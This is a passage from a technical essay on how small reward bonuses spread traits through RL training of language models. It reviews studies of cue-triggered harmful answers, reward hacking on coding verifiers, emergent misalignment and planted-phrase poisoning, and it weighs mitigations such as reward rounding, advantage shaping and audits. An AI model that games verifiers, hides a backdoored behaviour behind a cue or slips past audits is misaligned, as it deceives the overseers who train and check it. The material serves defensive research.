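The evidence for transfer is that mentions rose at the same time in responses with and without the prompt. Something else in training could have raised both rates, and a run without the Nerdy reward would have ruled that out. OpenAI reasonably concludes from all its evidence that the behavior transferred. GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's training still included the reward, and the model also learned from earlier models' answers.

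### Reused answers

A trait can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. In OpenAI's account, reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, and the model starts using the tic more often. Developers then use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic still more common. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

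Imitation alone should not amplify a phrase, because it only matches the phrase's rate in the data. But training a successor on a model's outputs raises the phrase's starting rate for the next round of reinforcement learning, so a phrase too rare to spread in one model could spread quickly in the next.

Choosing which answers to reuse can also amplify the phrase. Suppose a developer samples eight passing programs per task and keeps the one with the highest reward. If 2% of programs contain the phrase and the reward includes any bonus for it, $1-0.98^8$, or 15%, of the kept programs will contain it. Repeating the process with a model trained on those programs would raise the share to about 73%. OpenAI does not say how it selected the answers it reused.

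Reusing a model's outputs as training data can also remove the cue that triggers a behavior. If a dataset keeps an answer but drops the system prompt that produced it, the next model learns to give that answer without the prompt, so a behavior that was limited to certain contexts in the first model would become general in the next.

### When a penalty keeps the behavior scoped

GPT-5.4's training apparently did nothing to discourage goblins outside the Nerdy personality. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), a controlled study that did penalize a behavior outside its cue, found the opposite outcome. It used GRPO to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The reward favored answering harmful requests when they carried a particular stylistic cue and penalized answering the same requests without it.

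Over 60 updates, the share of 313 held-out requests that received a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% with the cue and stayed near zero without it. Rewording the requests in a second style also raised the share somewhat, while two other rewordings barely raised it, so the model had learned to respond to slightly more than the exact cue.

The researchers repeated the training on versions of the model that they first taught to follow a written constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. These models learned the behavior more slowly, reaching 51% to 71% after 60 updates. By 120 updates they had reached 85% to 91%, compared with 92% for the original model. Models taught a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the slowdown did not depend on that rule.

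In a further run of 150 updates, Khursheed and colleagues used an arbitrary cue to which the original model had never responded. By the end, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the cue and under 1% of requests without it. Midway through, however, it had also answered up to a third of the requests without the cue. The final model also responded to a paraphrase of the cue and, less strongly, to versions that negated it.

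The two-part logit produces the same temporary leak. Suppose half the prompts contain the cue and reward the phrase, while the other half penalize it by the same amount. With a starting rate of 1% and $a=1$, the rate of the phrase without the cue rises to about 11% and then falls. It rises because the model soon writes the phrase more often with the cue than without it, so the bonus raises the shared part of the logit more than the penalty lowers it. Once the rate with the cue nears 90%, the bonus has little further effect and the penalty outweighs it.

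A test without the cue could therefore detect the trait in a checkpoint from the middle of a run but miss it in the finished model. Khursheed and colleagues call their study deliberately artificial, because half of each batch carried the cue and the reward explicitly discouraged the behavior in the other half. They also tested the arbitrary cue in only one run.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), whether a model learned to respect restrictions depended on whether the reward distinguished between contexts. The researchers compared pairs of cases with the same task and score but different permissions. When the prompt restricted permissions, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. With the restriction still in the prompt, training that rewarded only task performance cut this to 25.0%, while training that also subtracted reward for violations raised it to 91.7%.

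The phrase "measure twice, cut once" falls between these cases. Ordinary environments neither reward nor penalize it, so training in them would not teach the model to leave it out. Its spread would depend mainly on how distinctive the poisoned prompts were.

### How well a cue absorbs a trait

Supervised fine-tuning offers a way to measure this spread because researchers have tried to confine unwanted traits to particular contexts. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes the instruction after training. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model learns less about how to behave in general.

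Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this works only if the instruction's meaning fits the trait. The model still showed some of the trait by default, though it very rarely gave misaligned answers. An instruction about one trait could also affect another. When they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, an instruction about Spanish changed how much the model learned to write in capitals, for reasons they could not explain. Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

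*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a newly trained word and attributes the leakage to learning that the word did not absorb. With no system prompt present, the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal state along a direction associated with recklessness. The trait leaked more when the shift was larger, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.94 across six combinations of model and task.

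Leakage also depended on the choice of word. On a set of programming problems, it ranged from 0.044 to 0.137 across four words, while repeated runs with the same word differed by only 0.014. A method for predicting which words would work was right in four of six cases on other tasks. A defender therefore cannot safely assume that an unusual prompt has confined a trait to prompts with the cue, and has to measure the trait rate on prompts without it.

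### Habits that carry over to similar tasks

Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded a behavior without penalizing it anywhere. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 50 updates on coding environments with exploitable verifiers, using 40 tasks per update and eight attempts at each. They then gave the model held-out tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that only a hack could pass. On tasks adapted from LiveCodeBench, the hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on tasks from real software projects and on text tasks with an exploitable grading rule.

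Control runs show that the reward caused the hacking. The two constitution-trained models tested hacked the LiveCodeBench tasks 52% and 13% of the time after training on exploitable environments. After the same number of updates on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, they did so 0.5% and 6.4% of the time.

Good behavior also stayed within settings like the ones where it was trained. In some runs, the researchers mixed in one-turn questions about following the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. These questions made up about a quarter of the training tokens but did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks. On the one-turn text tasks, which resembled the questions, the models hacked 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat. Discouraging a trait in conversation for a quarter of a run might therefore do little to reduce it in code.

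Because a model's behaviors share parameters, training also changed traits that no reward scored. The constitution included two arbitrary preferences, for six specific cheeses and for American companies, and after constitution training the models followed both almost every time. Ordinary bug-fixing training then cut the preference for American companies to 59.5% in one model and 77.0% in the other, but the cheese preference mostly survived. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the researchers trained each constitution only once.

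### When one trait brings others with it

In the cases so far, the same behavior appeared in new contexts. Rewarding one behavior can also produce different traits, as rewarding mentions of goblins may have led to mentions of raccoons and pigeons. The most studied example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using prompts that described ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time and became more misaligned on unrelated evaluations, including one where the model could frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned. When the training prompt stated that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but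 their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not.

The researchers then tried to change what the model associated with hacking before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model described hacking more favorably afterward, but reinforcement learning made it more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them.

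A different set of 19,000 documents linked hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate the two. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist answers much more often, while the documents alone or the hacking alone had little effect. Jose and Stastny, who tested one model and one environment, conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

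Misalignment stopped increasing once every answer in a group was a hack, because the advantages were near zero and the model stopped changing. A bonus for a phrase would also stop changing the model once every passing answer contained the phrase, so any side effects should mostly appear while the phrase is still spreading.

The effect is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used DAPO to train four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on exploitable coding tasks. When the prompts described the exploits, every model learned to hack under most of the KL weights tested, but average misalignment was only 4.0% to 6.4% even in the four runs the researchers singled out as worst. The largest model showed almost no increase over a comparison run with the exploits disabled.

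When the models knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Misalignment in the Olmo runs averaged 5.7% to 12.8%, driven mainly by the test about framing a colleague, where one run reached 65%. Khursheed and colleagues, using the smaller GPT-OSS model, found severe emergent misalignment in at most 0.5% of answers after every kind of training.

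Wider changes in behavior therefore depend heavily on the model and on what it already associates with the rewarded behavior. A stock phrase about carpentry has no obvious link to dishonesty or harm, so rewarding it is much less likely than rewarding hacking to make the model dishonest or harmful. The model could more plausibly start using other proverbs or a folksier tone, which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

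## Changes to rewards and advantages that weaken the effect

Developers rarely know in advance which trait an environment rewards, so searching for a particular phrase offers limited protection. Changing how the trainer turns rewards into updates can weaken the effect of a small bonus for any trait. Developers can remove the division by the group's standard deviation (as Dr. GRPO does), round the rewards, limit the influence of groups whose rewards vary little, reweight individual answers, or check a sample of answers more strictly and correct their rewards.

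### Rounding rewards to pass or fail

The trainer can replace every reward with 1 if the answer passed and 0 if it failed. A correct program with the phrase then gets 1 instead of 1.05, the rewards in an all-correct group are all equal, and the bonus has no effect under GRPO or Dr. GRPO. The trainer's code has to do this rounding because the defender can't trust the environment's code. If the environment reports only a total score, the trainer can use a cutoff to tell passes from failures, as long as passing and failing scores are far apart.

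Rounding rewards doesn't remove differences in pass rate. Suppose programs with the phrase pass 66% of the time and other programs pass 60% of the time. The difference in average reward is 0.06 before and after rounding. If both pass rates stayed constant, Dr. GRPO with groups of eight would raise the share of programs with the phrase from 1% to 90% in about 2,300 updates. Rounding treats a phrase that helps the model plan the same as one that triggers a flaw in the verifier, although the deletion test can distinguish them.

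Rounding also removes rewards that help a model learn. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in a LeetCode environment that gives a reward of 3.5 for a program that passes, 0.5 for one that compiles but fails, and 0 for anything else. A model that rarely writes valid code can learn from the 0.5, which rounding would remove. Losing partial credit can greatly reduce learning on hard problems, such as the competition problem in the experiments by Clay and colleagues, where the model learned far more with credit for intermediate steps. Capping every reward at 1 keeps partial credit and removes the bonus from full passes, but partly correct answers could still receive a bonus.

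Rounding rewards to small steps is an unreliable way to remove a small bonus. Rounding to the nearest tenth removes a bonus of 0.04 on a reward of 1.0, but it enlarges a bonus of 0.06 to 0.1. When scores vary continuously, a bonus of 0.05 lifts about half of the answers to the next step, a gain of 0.1 each, so the average bonus is unchanged.

### A floor under the standard deviation

A developer who wants to keep GRPO's division can set a minimum $s$ for the number it divides by:

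$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\max(\mathrm{std}(r),\, s)}.$$

With pass-or-fail rewards, the group size can guide the choice of $s$. In a group of eight with both passes and failures, the standard deviation is lowest, at $\sqrt{7}/8$ or 0.33, when exactly one program passes or exactly one fails. A floor of 0.33 therefore leaves every mixed group unchanged. In the all-correct group with two phrase programs and a bonus of 0.05, it cuts the phrase's lead from 2.31 to 0.15.

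| Floor $s$ | Bonus 0.005 | Bonus 0.05 | Bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 280 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 280 | 50 |
| 0.33 | 9,200 | 920 | 92 |

(Updates to raise the trait rate from 1% to 90% at step size 1, groups of eight, every program passes. Calculated with the one-logit model, not measured in training.)

The floor makes the size of the bonus matter again, but it doesn't stop the behavior from becoming more common. It has no effect unless it exceeds the standard deviation that the bonus creates. For example, if all eight programs in a group are correct and one contains the phrase, a bonus of 0.05 gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.017, so a floor of 0.01 changes nothing.

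The floor protects larger groups less, because the highest floor that leaves mixed groups unchanged is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which is 0.24 for 16 answers and 0.12 for 64. With 64 answers and that floor, a bonus of 0.05 would still give the phrase a lead of 0.40.

The constant that trainers already add to the denominator is far too small to act as a floor. Raising it to 0.33 would protect all-correct groups about as well as the floor but also halve the advantages in groups with a single failure.

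This drawback is greater when rewards are graded. If correct answers to a hard task differ by a few hundredths of a point for good reasons, a high floor slows learning of those differences as much as it slows learning of the phrase.

### Filtering or shrinking groups with little spread

The Pref-GRPO experiments showed that image generators trained with GRPO can learn from trivial differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) proposes several remedies.

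They recommend filtering out prompts whose images get nearly equal rewards, but their experiments don't test this. On pass-or-fail tasks, dropping every group of eight with a reward standard deviation below 0.33 would remove all-correct groups in which only some answers get a bonus of 0.05, because their standard deviation is at most 0.025. This would discard nothing useful, since an all-correct group without bonuses produces no update anyway. DAPO's filter would keep the groups in which only some answers get the bonus, because it drops only groups whose rewards have zero spread.

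At a pass rate of 90% and a trait rate of 1%, the filter removes about 95% of the push toward the phrase, leaving the weaker push from groups with failures. If the pass rate stayed at 90%, the remaining push would still raise the trait rate to 90% in about 2,200 updates.

The remedy that Sun and colleagues did test shrinks small advantages instead of dropping groups. They subtract the group mean to get a difference $\Delta r$ and replace it with

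$$\tilde A = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma},$$

where a positive $\gamma$ enlarges big differences relative to small ones. They also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

With $\gamma = 1$, consider an all-correct group of eight with two phrase programs, each 0.0375 above the mean, and another group of eight with a lone failure 0.875 below its mean. The failure's advantage is 23 times as large as a phrase program's before shaping and about 540 times as large afterward, so the phrase almost disappears from the update. In a group with four failures, shaping instead strengthens the phrase's effect, raising a phrase program's lead over a plain correct program from 5% to 10% of the plain correct program's lead over a failure. Shaping therefore works best in the groups where normalization amplified the bonus most.

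Dividing by the batch's standard deviation protects less as the model improves. Without the power, a bonus of 0.05 gives the phrase a lead of 0.11 when 60% of answers pass, 0.18 at 90% and 0.54 at 99%, because the divisor shrinks as failures become rarer. In Wang's experiments with household agents, a method that divided by the batch's standard deviation did not collapse, but those agents failed often enough to keep the standard deviation large.

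GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects, colors and positions. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 on it before reinforcement learning. Training with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, lowered the score to 0.54, while the shaped version scored 0.67. On a second benchmark with long prompts, the original model scored 69.2, the DanceGRPO model 65.7 and the shaped model 68.3. The method prevented most of the decline but improved little on the original model.

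These runs changed the normalization and the power together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The rewards also came from learned scorers, whose small differences are often noise. With an exact verifier, the small difference is the bonus itself. Shaping would weaken it only because it is small, so it would also weaken a deliberate format bonus of the same size.

### Weighting answers by how easily their sign flips

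A reward model can also make large errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) focus on the sign of the advantage, because a wrong sign makes the update reinforce a bad answer. For each answer, they calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign, and they give less weight to answers whose sign flips easily.

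Their reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers $h_j$, its *features*, and multiplies them by learned weights $w$. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change to $w$ that flips the sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert},$$

and the method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. An answer loses weight if its advantage is small or if its features are far from the group's average. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch has $\Delta_j$ below it. Those answers get a negative weight, which reverses their push.

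In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans. The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, beat human-written summaries 60.0% of the time after training with the method, compared with 21.0% after Dr. GRPO training. Results were closer for other models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.0% with the method and 66.9% with Dr. GRPO, while another method reached 78.3%. The weighting added negligible computation, as each update took about 7.5 seconds with or without it. The method still needed a KL penalty, because quality collapsed with or without the weighting when the penalty was very small.

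The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data, which is consistent with the method correcting the reward model's mistakes. The formula does not apply directly to a fixed verifier, such as a program that runs tests, which has no learned weights to change.

One could build an equivalent by giving each answer two features, whether it passed and whether it passed with the phrase, weighted 1 and $b$. In an all-correct group where some programs contain the phrase, every answer then has $\Delta_j = b$. With $b = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight is −1, and training would lower the phrase's probability as strongly as Dr. GRPO raised it. But this works only because one feature isolates the phrase, so the defender would already have to know about the trait.

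A learned reward model could pick up the preference for the phrase from altered training data. If the preference is strong, a small change to the reward model's weights doesn't flip the advantage's sign, and the answer keeps most of its weight in the policy update. Ono and colleagues describe a similar limit in methods that combine several reward models, which still reward a false cue when all the models share it. Sign-robust weighting therefore protects against fragile errors in a learned reward model but offers little protection against a consistent bonus, unless the bonus is small enough to resemble such an error.

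### Spot audits with a stronger verifier

Audits add information that the environment's reward lacks. Li and colleagues study a setting where a check that is easy to run decides the reward, and a more reliable check takes too many resources to run on every answer. They ask which passing answers to audit and what reward to give a "hack", an answer that passed by gaming the first check.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a large penalty can make up for rare audits. The average update then depends only on the audit probability times the size of the deduction, so auditing 5% of answers and deducting a full point for the phrase would exactly cancel a bonus of 0.05.

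The division defeats this approach, because a huge deduction also inflates the standard deviation. However large the deduction, the normalized advantage cannot fall below

$$-\frac{G-1}{\sqrt G},$$

or about −2.5 in a group of eight. This uses the standard deviation computed with $G-1$. With the convention in the earlier calculations, the limit is −2.65.

For example, a group might contain four hacks with a reward of 1.2 and four failures with a reward of 0.2. Each hack has a 28% chance of being audited, and the trainer scales up the deduction to compensate, so a caught hack gets a reward of −5.94. If the audit catches one hack, its advantage is −2.42, but the other three still get advantages of +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, training still slightly favors the hacks.

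The limit matters even more for a bonus in a group where every program is correct. A lone program with the phrase has an advantage of +2.65 if no audit catches it and −2.65 if one does, regardless of the size of the deduction, so random audits would have to catch the phrase at least half the time to stop it from spreading. In a group with four failures, the phrase's lead is only 0.10, so a large deduction on about 3% of its appearances would cancel it.

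Li and colleagues therefore change which answers they audit and how they penalize hacks. They set the reward for a caught hack as far below the failing reward as the passing reward is above it. If a pass earns 1.2 and a failure 0.2, a caught hack gets $2(0.2) - 1.2 = -0.8$. When all the passing answers in a group are hacks and the audit checks all of them, this flips the sign of every advantage and keeps its size the same. Giving caught hacks the ordinary failing reward would only bring the advantages to zero.

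Audits can check every answer in a group, starting with the groups that have the fewest passing answers, because a hack gains most when few other answers pass. In a group of 16, a hack's normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if it is one of eight and 0.25 if it is one of fifteen.

The test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that already hacked about a quarter of its LeetCode answers. The model trained for 40 more steps, with enough checks to cover a third of the passing answers.

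| Answers audited | Hacking rate, last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single answers | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

(All audits used the reflected penalty. Each range covers three runs, and the first row is a single run.)

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as auditing random groups, because there were fewer passing answers to check as hacking disappeared. In a single-run comparison that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the ordinary failing reward left hacking at 46%, while the reflected penalty reduced it to 0.04%. Checking 10% of passing answers failed in both runs, and checking 20% succeeded in both.

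The method interfered little with ordinary learning. In the LeetCode runs, accuracy on new problems did not differ detectably between this method and random group audits. On an arithmetic task with a 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was within about two points of that from auditing every passing answer, with 28% as many checks. Scaled-up penalties on random single answers also suppressed hacking on that task when the trainer did not divide by the group's standard deviation, but accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower. In the one run with that division, the hacking rate was 19%.

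The evidence comes from short runs in two environments, and the runs began after hacking had emerged. The researchers also assume the stronger check is reliable, and they warn that training would push the policy toward any blind spots in it.

Their order of audits would be wrong for a phrase bonus because it leaves all-correct groups until last, and those groups push the policy hardest toward the phrase. A defender would do better to start with all-correct groups whose rewards differ. At a trait rate of 1%, these are only about 8% of all-correct groups of eight. Reflecting the phrase's reward about the plain passing reward would turn 1.05 into 0.95 and reverse the update.

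An audit can weaken the effect only if it covers the trait. In the LeetCode runs, a hack was a program that supplied its own test function and failed the real tests. Many programs supplied their own test function but also passed the real tests, so the stronger verifier counted them as correct, and their rewards kept reinforcing the behavior. With random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers supplied their own test function by the end of training, although at most 52% were hacks.

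Auditing the groups with the fewest passes removed the habit along with the hacks, because the habit often led to failures that the audit caught. A comment such as "measure twice, cut once" has no such link to failure, so a full test suite would pass a program with or without it, and more audits of that kind would never lower the phrase's advantage. A useful audit would rescore the program with a trusted copy of the verifier or run the deletion test.

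### Why ranking rewards can backfire

Rewards based on rankings, such as the win rates in Pref-GRPO, help against noise because they don't depend on the size of each score. If one faulty score in a group of eight is 100 and the rest are 0 or 1, GRPO gives the faulty answer an advantage of +2.65 and every other answer about −0.38, which nearly erases the difference between passing and failing. With win rates, the faulty answer only moves to the top of the ranking. Each win rate also averages seven comparisons, so one mistaken comparison changes it by only 1/7.

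With an exact verifier, the same property turns a small bonus into a full win, as in the earlier all-correct group of eight. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result from a training run. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate of programs with the phrase exceeds that of programs without it by 4/7 in every all-correct group of eight that contains both, for any bonus above zero. Even without division by the standard deviation, ranking would turn a bonus of 0.05 into one of 0.57. In the one-logit model, the phrase's probability would then climb from 1% to 90% in about 240 updates instead of about 2,800.

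Noise in the scores would make the comparisons less one-sided, but an exact verifier adds no noise. Counting scores within 0.1 of each other as ties would cancel a bonus of 0.05 in all-correct groups, but it would also hide real quality differences of that size.
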